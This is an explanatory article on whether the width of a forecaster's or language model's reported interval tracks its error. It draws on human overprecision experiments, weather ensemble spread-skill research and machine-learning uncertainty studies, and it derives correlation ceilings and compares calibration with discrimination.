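# Does the width of a language model's reported interval track its error?

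## Reported intervals and how they are judged

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate an unknown number with a range as well as a single figure. For example, a user might ask for a range that should contain the true value with 90% confidence. If a model can identify its less reliable answers, its ranges should be wider on questions where its errors are larger. Researchers test this by correlating range width with error size. Most of the ideas behind the test predate language models and come from weather forecasting and psychological experiments on people.

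In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave a range of models 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles. One question was about the annual silver supply deficit in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces. Suppose a model gives a point estimate, its best single figure, of 100 and a reported interval of 70 to 150 with a nominal level of 90%. The width is the upper bound minus the lower, here 80. The error is the distance between the point estimate and the truth, here 17.6. The interval is a hit because it contains 117.6; it would have been a miss if the deficit had been 160. Coverage is the share of hits over a set of questions, so a model with 750 hits on 1,000 questions has a coverage of 75%. Some researchers, including Qin and Andriushchenko, use the midpoint of the interval as the point estimate, which here would be 110 and reduce the error to 7.6.

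In statistics, a 90% confidence interval is computed from a sample by a fixed method. If a pollster repeatedly interviewed samples of 1,000 voters and computed an interval from each, about nine in ten of those intervals would contain the true share of voters. The model's 70 to 150 isn't computed from a sample in this way. It states a belief about one number, the silver deficit of one year. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers often call such ranges confidence intervals too, which causes some confusion. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, describes a probability in this sense as the expression of "a purely internal state", with no correct value in the world to compare it with. A single miss doesn't show that the 90% is wrong, because one in ten such intervals should miss, so checking it requires a set of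 intervals.

Calibration is agreement between the nominal level and the coverage over a set of questions. Discrimination is how well the reported uncertainty separates questions with large errors from questions with small ones. For example, a plumber might tell every customer to expect a visit between eight and six, and keep to that window nine times out of ten. As a 90% interval, the window is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for the house next door as for a farm at the end of a flooded road, so it doesn't show which arrival times are hard to predict. Another plumber who promises to be within ten minutes of the stated time for the house and within an hour for the farm, but misses half of all these windows, discriminates well and is badly calibrated.

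For yes-or-no forecasts, such as the chance of rain, these two qualities appear as separate terms in a formula. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a result that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. It starts from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), and splits it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty of the events + miscalibration − resolution

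Resolution is Murphy's term for a forecaster's ability to sort days into groups with different frequencies of rain. If it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster predicts 30% every day, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have no resolution. The forecaster's score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which comes entirely from the uncertainty of the events.

Discrimination with intervals is harder to observe, because any one error is partly luck. A model with almost no information about silver may still answer 117 by chance. A good forecaster can know at most its error scale, σ, beforehand, which is the typical size of its errors on questions of that kind. The error on a particular question is one random draw at that scale.

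### Scoring a single interval

Coverage alone is a poor target because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a model that always answers "minus infinity to infinity" has perfect coverage. Rewarding people for exactly 90% coverage does not help much. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The case for overconfidence is overstated* says the best response to such a reward over ten questions is to give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one absurd interval, such as a UK population of one to two million.

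The usual remedy is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. Write l and u for the lower and upper bounds, y for the true value, and α for the share of misses that the nominal level allows, so that α = 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then:

- if y lies inside the interval, score = u − l
- if y lies below it, score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y)
- if y lies above it, score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u)

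An interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty grows with the distance from the true value to the nearest bound. For a 90% interval, it is 20 times that distance.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe their 1995 study, which showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The true number was 159. If both are 90% intervals, the wide one contains the true number and scores its width, 250. The narrow one misses by 9 but gets the better (lower) score, 10 + 20 × 9 = 190. At the 95% level, where each unit of distance adds 40, the wide interval does better because it still scores 250 while the narrow one scores 370. The two scores are equal at a nominal level of about 92.5%. Participants knew the true number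 when they chose between the estimates, and 90% preferred the narrow one.

The factor 2/α gives forecasters an incentive to report their intervals honestly. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether to raise the upper bound of a 90% interval by one unit. This always adds 1 to the score, and it subtracts 20 if the truth lies above the new bound. Raising the bound therefore improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of a value above it is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound, so the best interval leaves out 5% of her probability on each side, which makes it an honest 90% interval. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report gives a forecaster a better expected score than reporting what she believes.

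The interval score does not isolate discrimination, which is whether a model gives wider intervals on questions where its error is larger. A model that knows a great deal can earn a good average score by giving similarly narrow intervals on every question. Researchers therefore use correlation to measure discrimination.

### Two kinds of correlation

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For Pearson's coefficient, each question's interval width and error are expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below their respective averages. The two values are multiplied, and the products are averaged over all questions. The result lies between −1 and +1, and zero means that width and error show no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, with the narrowest interval and the smallest error each ranked 1.

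Spearman's coefficient depends only on the order of the values, whereas a single extreme value can change Pearson's substantially. For example, suppose four questions have widths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and errors of 1, 2, 3 and 40. Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the widths and errors have the same order. Pearson's is 0.80 because the error of 40 lies far from the straight line through the other three points. Some studies correlate width with hits instead of errors, counting a hit as 1 and a miss as 0.

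### What the experiments on people found

In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, first circulated in 1969, Alpert and Raiffa (2013) studied how well untrained people state their uncertainty about quantities and whether training helps. Their subjects, most of them from Harvard Business School, named a value that they thought the truth had a 1% chance of falling below, then a value with a 25% chance, and so on up to 99%. The 1% and 99% values form a 98% interval, and the 25% and 75% values form a 50% interval.

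Both the 50% and the 98% intervals were much too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes Alpert and Raiffa's finding that twice as many true values fell outside the 50% intervals as inside. The post calculates that, if beliefs follow a bell curve, people would need to widen these ranges by a factor of about 1.5, because an interval that catches a third of the true values reaches 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre and one that catches half reaches 0.67. The 98% intervals did worse. In the figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate, 39% of two groups' intervals missed the true value before training, when only 2% should have. After Alpert and Raiffa showed these subjects their results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", the misses fell to 23% on ten new questions.

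Moore and Healy define overprecision as excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs. They cite Alpert and Raiffa and later experiments, including Soll and Klayman (2004), as evidence that people's 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time. Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that the models' nominal 99% intervals contained the correct answer about 65% of the time.

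Overprecision is not universal, though. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe two experiments in which weather forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature. The actual temperature fell outside 27% of the intervals in one experiment and 21% in the other, close to the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. The forecasters had been stating probabilities for a living, but the review leaves open whether training, experience or the task explains their success.

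Poor coverage is only weak evidence about whether people give wider intervals where their errors are larger. Yaniv and Foster studied this directly, using 42 general-knowledge questions on subjects from history to sport and three groups of about 44 respondents each. One group gave 95% intervals, and another gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus figure. For each question, the third group chose one of up to six scales of different fineness (such as a century, a decade or a single year) and marked one interval on it.

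The 95% intervals contained the truth 43% of the time. For each person, Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider the intervals would have to be to reach 95%, and the median factor was 17. Someone who put the US population at 200 to 260 million would have to stretch the range to anything up to 740 million. Under a bell curve, going from 43% to 95% takes a factor of only about 3.5, so people's worst errors were far larger than their typical ones would suggest. (With 42 questions a 95% hit rate leaves room for two misses, which means that each person's factor depends entirely on their third-worst answer.)

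Yet width correlated closely with error. Yaniv and Foster computed the correlation between log width and log error separately for each person. The average was 0.76 for the 95% intervals, 0.71 for the plus-or-minus estimates and 0.82 for the scales. The slope was about 0.83, so an interval twice as wide came with an error roughly 1.8 times as large. They concluded that an intuitive interval is better read as a prediction of the size of the error than as a range that contains the truth with some high probability.

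Those correlations probably overstate how well respondents could tell which of their answers were less accurate. The questions mixed dates with heights and populations, and almost anyone will give a wider interval, and make a larger error, for the height of Everest in feet than for the year of an invention. The results by scale are more convincing evidence of discrimination, since each question had its own set of scales. Intervals on the finest scale contained the true answer 56% of the time. Yaniv and Foster calculate that only 5% would have done so if respondents had used that scale for every question. Respondents evidently kept the finest scale for questions where they had good reason to be that precise.

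Yaniv and Foster argue that the intervals were so narrow overall because people treat an estimate as part of a conversation, where a range of 50 to 300 is correct but useless. In support, the group asked for 95% intervals did not give significantly wider ranges than the other two groups. On this account, people narrow their intervals partly to be helpful, so low coverage does not measure self-knowledge alone. Work on experts fits this account. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information-technology professionals and students at UC San Diego about both the industry and the university. The midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the truth, but experts and novices were about equally overconfident, so the experts must also have given narrower intervals.

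Researchers inferred self-knowledge from this kind of correlation before these studies. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention several experiments from the early 1970s in which the spread of people's estimates correlated with their error, and they take this as a sign of "partial sensitivity" to how much people do or do not know. They also mention an exception, in which Pratt had a single expert predict attendance at 175 films or double features at two local cinemas over more than a year and found no such correlation. This expert was not badly calibrated by the standards of the time. Only 5% of the true figures fell outside the bounds the expert considered astonishingly low or high, while for most groups in the review, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside their 98% intervals.

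The same set of answers can yield a positive or a negative relation between interval width and hit rate, depending on whether the researcher compares people or questions. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) reports five experiments in which people who gave narrower intervals had lower hit rates, while questions that drew narrower intervals on average had higher ones. If two people know equally much, the intervals of the one who gives narrower ones will contain the true answer less often. But when a whole group gives narrow intervals for a question, the likely reason is that most of them know the answer fairly well.

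## What the correlation between width and error measures

Yaniv and Foster found an average correlation of 0.76 between log width and log error. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what a perfect forecaster would score. Even someone who knows her error scale on every question would score below 1, because any one error is partly luck.

A simple model treats each error as a scale multiplied by luck. On question i,

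error = σᵢ × |z|

Here σᵢ is the forecaster's error scale on that question, z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and |z| is its size regardless of sign. Half the time |z| is below 0.67, and about one time in twenty it is above 2. An ideal forecaster knows every σᵢ and reports a width proportional to it. For a 90% interval the width is 3.29σᵢ, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre.

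Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 10 million ounces for this year's silver deficit and 20 million for the deficit five years from now. She correctly makes the second interval twice as wide, but the second error will still be smaller than the first about 30% of the time. If the typical errors differ by a factor of three, this happens about 20% of the time. If they are nearly equal, it happens almost half the time, as Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, a comparison of ways to test the uncertainty estimates of machine-learning models in chemistry.

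According to Pernot (2022) in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, large errors should come only from predictions with a large stated uncertainty, but small errors can come from any prediction. For example, a forecaster with an error scale of 100 lands within 10 of the truth about 8% of the time. A plot of signed errors against stated uncertainty therefore looks like a fan rather than a line. Averaging errors removes most of the chance variation. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated one error at each of ten increasing error scales and got a Spearman correlation of 0.56 between error and scale. When they averaged 100 errors at each scale, the correlation rose to 1.0.

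### The highest possible correlation

Pearson's coefficient also equals the covariance of the two quantities (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying every width by the same constant doesn't change the coefficient, so σ can stand in for the ideal forecaster's width. The derivation uses two facts about the bell curve: |z| averages √(2/π), about 0.80, and z² averages 1.

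- On questions with scale σ, the average error is √(2/π) × σ. Luck is independent of σ, so the covariance of σ and error is √(2/π) times the variance of σ.
- The variance of the error is its mean square minus its squared mean, which comes to mean(σ²) − (2/π) × mean(σ)².

Squaring the covariance, dividing by the two variances and simplifying gives

r² = (2/π)(1 − g) / (1 − (2/π)g), where g = mean(σ)² / mean(σ²)

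The ratio g is close to 1 when the error scales are nearly the same on every question, and it approaches 0 as they become more unequal. Even at g = 0, r² is only 2/π, so r stays below about 0.80.

Error scales can't be negative and often differ by multiples, so it is natural to assume that log σ follows a bell curve. If its standard deviation is s, then g = exp(−s²) and

r² = (2/π)(1 − exp(−s²)) / (1 − (2/π)exp(−s²))

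With logarithms the calculation is shorter, because they turn multiplication by luck into addition: log error = log σ + log |z|. The variance of log σ is s² and the variance of log |z| is π²/8, about 1.23. An ideal forecaster's log width shares only the log σ part, so

r = s / √(s² + π²/8)

The table shows both ceilings. The second column illustrates s by giving the ratio of the largest to the smallest error scale, excluding the most extreme 5% of questions.

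| s | Largest σ ÷ smallest σ (middle 95%) | Ceiling, raw values | Ceiling, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

With s = 0.5, some questions are seven times as hard as others, yet a forecaster who knows exactly how hard each question is gets a correlation of only 0.53, or 0.41 in logarithms. The log ceiling is lower when the error scales are close together because a lucky error near zero has a very large negative logarithm. It can approach 1 as the scales move further apart because luck adds the same amount of variation to the logs regardless of the distance between them.

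Spearman's coefficient has no equally simple formula, but simulations give similar values. Pernot generated 1,000 errors from stated uncertainties that ranged over a factor of five and got a rank correlation of 0.49. Rasmussen and colleagues got 0.31 for a threefold range, which they consider more realistic for chemical data. The abstract of *Uncertain of uncertainties?* reports that a single toy model scored 0.05 on one test set and 0.65 on another.

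Under this model, Yaniv and Foster's correlation of 0.76 requires an s of at least 1.3. At that value, a question one standard deviation harder than the typical one has an error scale nearly four times as large. That much variation is plausible for such a mixed quiz, but the correlation for the same respondents would probably have been much lower on questions about dates alone, even if they knew the limits of their knowledge just as well.

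### Spread and skill in weather forecasting

Meteorologists worked out the maximum correlation for raw values in the early 1990s. Weather centres run the same forecast many times, for example from slightly different starting conditions, and call the set of runs an ensemble. The spread of the runs corresponds to interval width, and the error is the distance between the ensemble's average and the actual weather. Researchers hoped that a wide spread would warn of a poor forecast, and they tested this by correlating spread with error, which they called the spread–skill correlation.

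Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, credit the √(2/π) limit to Houtekamer (1993), whose model also assumed that log spread is normally distributed. They put s, the standard deviation of log spread, at 0.3 to 0.5 for real ensembles, which limits the correlation to between 0.36 and 0.53. In the studies they cite, on subjects from cyclone tracks to rainfall, correlations generally do not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. Correlations that high are above the limit for s = 0.5, so some of those studies probably had more variable spread or averaged errors over an area, which reduces the random variation in the errors.

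If the ceiling depends on s, the correlation should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, found this geographical pattern in operational US forecasts. They also argue that spread is most useful as a warning when it is unusually large or small for the location. Even in favourable places, the spread varied only modestly. In NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, a map based on 21 winters in a simplified atmospheric model shades the areas where s exceeds 0.28, the value at which the ceiling is 0.34.

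In *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster studied European rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin, made one to ten days ahead. To find the correlation between spread and error that a perfect ensemble would have, they treated one randomly chosen run as the actual weather. The real correlations at two lead times were similar, 0.33 and 0.36, but the first was about half the perfect ensemble's 0.68 and the second was nearly three-quarters of its 0.49. They also show that correlating squared error with variance, instead of absolute error with standard deviation, lowers the maximum possible correlation from 0.80 to √(1/3), or 0.58.

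Meteorologists concluded that a low correlation between spread and error does not by itself indicate a bad ensemble. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Spread skill correlation* explains that the spread estimates the expected error, not the error in an individual case. In *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, Leutbecher therefore compares average spread with the typical error over a large sample, then repeats the comparison among forecasts with similar spread.

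Meteorologists also found that knowing the error scale for each case may help less than it seems to. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts by perfect 50-member ensembles with s = 0.5. They predicted the size of each error from that forecast's own ensemble and, separately, from the record of all past errors. Using the ensemble instead of the record improved a standard accuracy score by only 6%, and the gain was largest when the spread was extreme.

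### When the reported widths are noisy

The ideal forecaster knows σ exactly. A person or a language model has at best a rough sense of it. To represent this, add to each log width a random amount with standard deviation τ that has nothing to do with the question's difficulty. The variance of log width rises to s² + τ², while its covariance with log error stays at s², so

r = s² / √((s² + τ²)(s² + π²/8))

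If s = 0.5 and τ = 1, the noise typically multiplies or divides a width by 2.7, while real differences in difficulty typically amount to a factor of only 1.6. The correlation is then 0.25 / √(1.25 × 1.48), or about 0.18.

Widths that have a correlation of 0.18 with error are useful for deciding which answers to double-check, even though 0.18 looks negligible compared with 1. If the same forecaster answers many questions and a researcher sorts the answers by width, the average error in the widest tenth is about 2.2 times that in the narrowest tenth. (For the ideal forecaster with s = 0.5, the ratio is 5.8.)

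Rasmussen and colleagues found much the same in real data. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how molecules divide between an oily solvent and water. They used the disagreement among the trees as the model's stated uncertainty. On 5,000 test molecules, uncertainty and error had a rank correlation of just 0.14. But when they sorted the molecules by uncertainty into groups of 250, the typical error in the most uncertain group was close to twice that in the least uncertain one.

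Rasmussen and colleagues also tested a neural network whose stated uncertainty had a correlation of −0.04 with its error. Most of the uncertainties were not useful for ranking predictions by error, and the researchers advise against using them to pick out reliable predictions. But predictions with the very highest uncertainties were more likely to have large errors, which could not be seen from a single correlation over the whole set.

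### Comparing the correlation with its ceiling

Without a reference value, researchers have read similar correlations in opposite ways. Rasmussen and colleagues describe one group that found values between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainty estimates a useful proxy for error, and another that found 0.52 and warned against relying on the ranking. A natural remedy is to divide the observed correlation by its ceiling. In logarithms the noise formula splits neatly into two factors:

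r = [s / √(s² + τ²)] × [s / √(s² + π²/8)]

The right-hand factor is the ceiling, and the left-hand factor is the correlation between log width and log σ, which measures how well the forecaster knows her own error scale. In the example above, this correlation is 0.18 divided by 0.41, or about 0.44, so she knows her error scale moderately well.

Nobody observes s, so Rasmussen and colleagues use simulation. They treat each stated uncertainty as correct, draw a random error at that scale, compute the correlation, and repeat this about 1,000 times. For nine random forests, the observed correlations were 0.10 to 0.14 and the simulated ones were 0.18 to 0.21. The forests fell short of the simulated correlations, which were themselves far below 1.

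This method measures the variation in the stated uncertainties, which is not the same as the variation in the true error scales. If the widths are noisy, it sets the standard too high. For the forecaster with s = 0.5 and τ = 1, it would put the log ceiling at 0.71 instead of 0.41, and her self-knowledge would appear to be 0.26 instead of 0.45. If the widths vary too little, it sets the standard too low. For one neural network, Rasmussen and colleagues found an observed correlation of 0.23 and a simulated one of 0.13. When they rescaled the network's uncertainties to cover a wider range, the simulated value rose to 0.24.

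We can also estimate s from the errors. Under the model, the variance of log error is s² + 1.23, so subtracting 1.23 leaves s². This assumes the luck follows a bell curve. If very large and very small errors are more common than under a bell curve, the estimate of s is too high, and the forecaster looks worse than she is. The method also can't use an exactly correct answer, because its error is zero and zero has no logarithm.

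Hopson and colleagues divide by the ceiling in a more demanding way. Their score is

(r − r_ref) / (r_perfect − r_ref)

where r_ref is the correlation that some cheap alternative achieves. With r_ref = 0 this is the plain ratio. One of their alternatives was a statistical rule that predicts the error from the size of the forecast itself, for example a larger error when the forecast is for heavier rain. This rule did better than the spread of the European ensemble. A positive correlation, even one near its ceiling, therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows more about her errors than such a rule would.

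### Comparing averages

Comparing averages is often simpler than using the single-case correlation. A researcher sorts the questions by width, divides them into equal groups and computes the mean error in each. For well-calibrated 90% intervals under the bell-curve model, the mean error should be about 0.24 times the width (0.80 / 3.29), so questions with intervals about 80 wide should have a mean error of about 19.

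This comparison shows calibration and discrimination separately. If the mean error is half the width in every group, the forecaster discriminates well, but her intervals are only about half as wide as they should be. If the mean error is the same in every group, the widths contain no information about difficulty, even if they are about right on average. *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles* defines a perfect relationship between spread and error as agreement between the ensemble's variance and the variance of its errors within every class of spread.

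Machine-learning researchers now often report both kinds of measure. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports Spearman's coefficient for the order of the errors and a comparison over 15 equal groups for their size. Rescaling the uncertainties leaves the rank correlation unchanged, so the paper describes it as isolating how informative the uncertainty is, but the coefficient also depends on how much the error scale varies across the test set. Kong (2026), in *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration*, evaluates the link between uncertainty and error alongside coverage, width and interval scores. One of Kong's baselines gives every forecast the same width, so its correlation is undefined.

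Some researchers then correlate the group averages with the widths. Hopson and colleagues show that this correlation approaches 1 for a perfect ensemble, which makes it easier to interpret than the single-case version. But given enough questions, it approaches 1 even if the error scales hardly differ. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, warns that a spread–skill correlation can be high even when the uncertainty varies too little, relative to its average level, to be worth forecasting. This warning applies to group averages but not to single errors, for which, under the model above, r can't exceed about 0.13 if the error scales vary by only 10% around their mean. For group averages, the ratio of the mean error in the widest group to that in the narrowest is more informative, because it shows how large the differences are.

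A regression line can do the same job without groups. In *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, Van Schaeybroeck (2015) takes logarithms of both spread and error and fits a straight line. Under the model, an ideal forecaster's line has a slope of 1 whatever the value of s, because luck scatters the points around the line without changing its slope. Yaniv and Foster's slope of 0.83 was fairly close to this. For the noisy forecaster the slope is s² / (s² + τ²), or 0.2, so an interval twice as wide has an error only 15% larger.

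But a low slope could mean either that a forecaster knows her error scales perfectly and exaggerates the differences between them, or that she reports differences of about the right size that are mostly noise. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* describes this ambiguity in temperature forecasts and concludes that the two cases are hard to tell apart without a reliable estimate of how closely spread follows the actual uncertainty. The correlation divided by its ceiling estimates this. It would be 1 for the forecaster who exaggerates and 0.45 for the noisy one in the example.

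Another option is a confidence curve, which shows how the mean error of the remaining predictions falls as a researcher discards the most uncertain ones. Researchers usually compare it with the curve of an "oracle", whose stated uncertainty matches its actual error. In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, Pernot (2022) proposes a fairer reference, the curve that would result if each error were drawn at random from a distribution with the stated uncertainty as its spread.

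In all of these comparisons with an ideal, a forecaster can match the ideal by varying its spread less from one forecast to another. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) gives an example from forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the flow of the Brahmaputra. Statistical correction could make the relation between spread and error as good as a perfect ensemble's, but could also remove some of the information that the varying spread could have carried. The paper therefore recommends checking separately whether the spread varies enough to be useful and whether its variations match those of the expected error.

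## Why calibration, hits and correlation come apart

The same forecasters can rank in different orders on coverage, width–error correlation and width–hit correlation. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an error scale σ of 1, and half are hard, with a σ of 4. Five forecasters make equally accurate point estimates, and their errors follow a bell curve. Each gives 90% intervals centred on her point estimate, so an interval's half-width is the distance from the estimate to either bound.

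- A knows σ for every question and uses the correct half-width, 1.645σ.
- B also knows every σ but uses only 0.674σ.
- C uses 5.13 for every question.
- D tosses a coin to choose between 1 and 4.
- E knows which questions are hard but widens her intervals too little. She uses 1.645 for easy questions and 2.5 for hard ones.

Over a large number of questions, their results would be:

| Forecaster | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Coverage, all | Width–error correlation | Width–hit correlation |
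|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ideal) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.56 | 0 |
| B (too narrow) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0 |
| C (one width) | 100% | 80% | 90% | undefined | undefined |
| D (random) | 84% | 44% | 64% | 0 | +0.42 |
| E (widens too little) | 90% | 47% | 68% | 0.56 | −0.46 |

A and B have the same width–error correlation, 0.56, although A's intervals contain the true value 90% of the time and B's only 50%. Each of B's intervals is 0.41 times as wide as A's, and multiplying every width by the same number doesn't change the correlation. 0.56 is also the highest possible correlation for this set of questions.

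E also reaches the ceiling. With only two widths, the correlation depends on which questions get the wider one, not on how much wider it is. If E's half-width for hard questions were 1.65 instead of 2.5, her correlation would still be 0.56, but her intervals would contain the true value for only about a third of those questions.

C gives every interval the same width. Her intervals are far too wide for the easy questions and too narrow for the hard ones, but these errors cancel, so her overall coverage is right. Because her widths don't vary, they don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, and their correlations with error are undefined.

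The interval score, where lower is better, doesn't isolate discrimination here either. At the 90% level the averages are 10.3 for A, 14.0 for C, 17.5 for E, 18.3 for B and 20.6 for D. C beats B, although B knows exactly how hard each question is and C treats them all alike. But B's problem is much easier to fix, because multiplying all her widths by 2.44 turns her into A, and no single multiplier can do that for C.

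### What the width–hit correlation measures

A high width–error correlation is a sign of self-knowledge and zero is a sign of its absence, but the width–hit correlation can't be read the same way. Ranking the table by width–hit correlation puts D, who tosses a coin, first and E, who knows which questions are hard, last.

An interval with half-width h contains the true value when the error, σ|z|, is less than h. The chance of a hit therefore depends only on h/σ, the half-width relative to the error scale. This ratio is 1.645 on every question for A and 0.674 for B, so their wide intervals contain the true value as often as their narrow ones. D's wide intervals are no more likely than her narrow ones to fall on hard questions, so they contain the true value more often, 84% of the time against 44%. E's ratio falls from 1.645 on easy questions to 0.625 on hard ones, so her wider intervals miss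 more often.

Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, prove in general that if a forecaster's chance of a hit is exactly 90% on every question, then width and hits are independent, so their correlation is zero. The question determines the width, so the width can tell you at most what kind of question it is, and the chance of a hit is the same for every kind. They propose the absolute size of the width–hit correlation as a measure of how far a set of intervals departs from this ideal, and as far as they know, they are the first to use it this way.

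Feldman and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated data in which 80% of cases belong to a predictable group and 20% to a much more variable one. They trained a neural network to predict the bounds of 90% intervals. In the predictable group, its intervals were 1.55 wide on average and contained 80% of the true values. In the variable group, they were 6.45 wide and contained 68%. Like E, the network gave wider intervals to the cases that were harder to predict, but didn't widen them enough. If every interval had its group's average width, the correlation between width and hits would be about −0.12. Feldman and colleagues then trained a network with an added penalty for any dependence between width and hits. The average width in the variable group rose to 9.33, and the intervals contained 86% of the true values in the predictable group and 83% in the variable one.

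A width–hit correlation of zero doesn't prove that the intervals are good, however. *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes* (2022) describes it as necessary but not sufficient for correct coverage on every question. B's coverage, for example, is the same on every question but wrong by the same amount on each. If C varied her half-width at random by 0.1 in either direction, her width–error correlation would be 0 and her width–hit correlation only about 0.01. She would look almost perfect on the width–hit correlation alone, though the two measures together would correctly show that her widths are nearly meaningless.

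The sign of the correlation has a simple interpretation under the bell-curve model for log widths and log error scales. What matters is whether width rises faster or slower than σ, and

covariance of log width with log(width/σ) = variance of log width × (1 − slope)

where the slope is that of the regression line that predicts log error from log width. If the slope is 1, the width–hit correlation is zero. If the slope is below 1, the widths exaggerate the differences in error and the correlation is positive. If it is above 1, they understate the differences and the correlation is negative. Yaniv and Foster's slope of 0.83 would make it slightly positive.

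The width–hit correlation is therefore closer to a test of calibration than of discrimination. It shows whether coverage changes with width, but a study that reports only this correlation leaves open whether the model's intervals are wider where its answers are less reliable. A value near zero could come from an ideal forecaster, from one who is equally overprecise on every question, or from one who gives nearly the same width every time. For questions that differ as much as these, a width–error correlation near zero would rule out the first two.

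A more direct check is to group the intervals by width and compute the coverage in each group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends reporting the lowest coverage in any group. D's lowest coverage would be 44% and E's 47%, so both would clearly fail. C would pass because all her intervals belong to one group.

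### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who chooses widths at random can pass a calibration test, even though D's overall coverage is only 64%. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the error on every question is drawn from a bell curve with a scale of 1. For each question, the forecaster draws a random number from the same bell curve, ignores its sign and uses it as the scale of the Cauchy distribution (a curve with very heavy tails) she states as her forecast. The error divided by her scale then follows a Cauchy distribution exactly, because the ratio of two independent draws from this bell curve does. Her 90% intervals therefore contain the true value 90% of the time, her 50% intervals 50% of the time, and so on at every level.

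Her widths are random, so their correlation with her errors is zero. Her width–hit correlation at the 90% level is still about +0.39, for the same reason as D's. A researcher who took either her coverage or this positive correlation as evidence of self-knowledge would be wrong.

To address this, Levi and colleagues group predictions by stated uncertainty and compare each group's stated uncertainty with its typical error, as meteorologists do with spread. D would fail this test because her typical error (root mean squared error) is 2.9 whether her interval is narrow or wide. Levi and colleagues also report how much the stated uncertainties vary relative to their mean, because a forecaster who stated her overall typical error as the uncertainty for every question would otherwise pass.

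The same separation appears when language models state their confidence in answers that are either right or wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares two hypothetical models. The first is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer. The second is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model is worse calibrated, but only its confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

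In tests of real models, good calibration did not reliably come with good discrimination. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with less stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across models, calibration and AUROC had little correlation, and almost none when the researchers inferred uncertainty from words such as "probably" and "might". In *System Switch* (2026), a study of when a fast model should hand a decision to slower reasoning, the two best-calibrated models among those without task-specific training ranked only in the middle by AUROC on 600 questions.

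Accuracy doesn't guarantee discrimination either. Cacioli compared four small open models on 224,000 answers to factual questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. On one set of questions, the most accurate model was right 63% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.76, while the least accurate was right 48% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.85. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the ranking depended on how the answers were marked. An earlier version of the paper used an automatic marker that often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected this, one model fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was.

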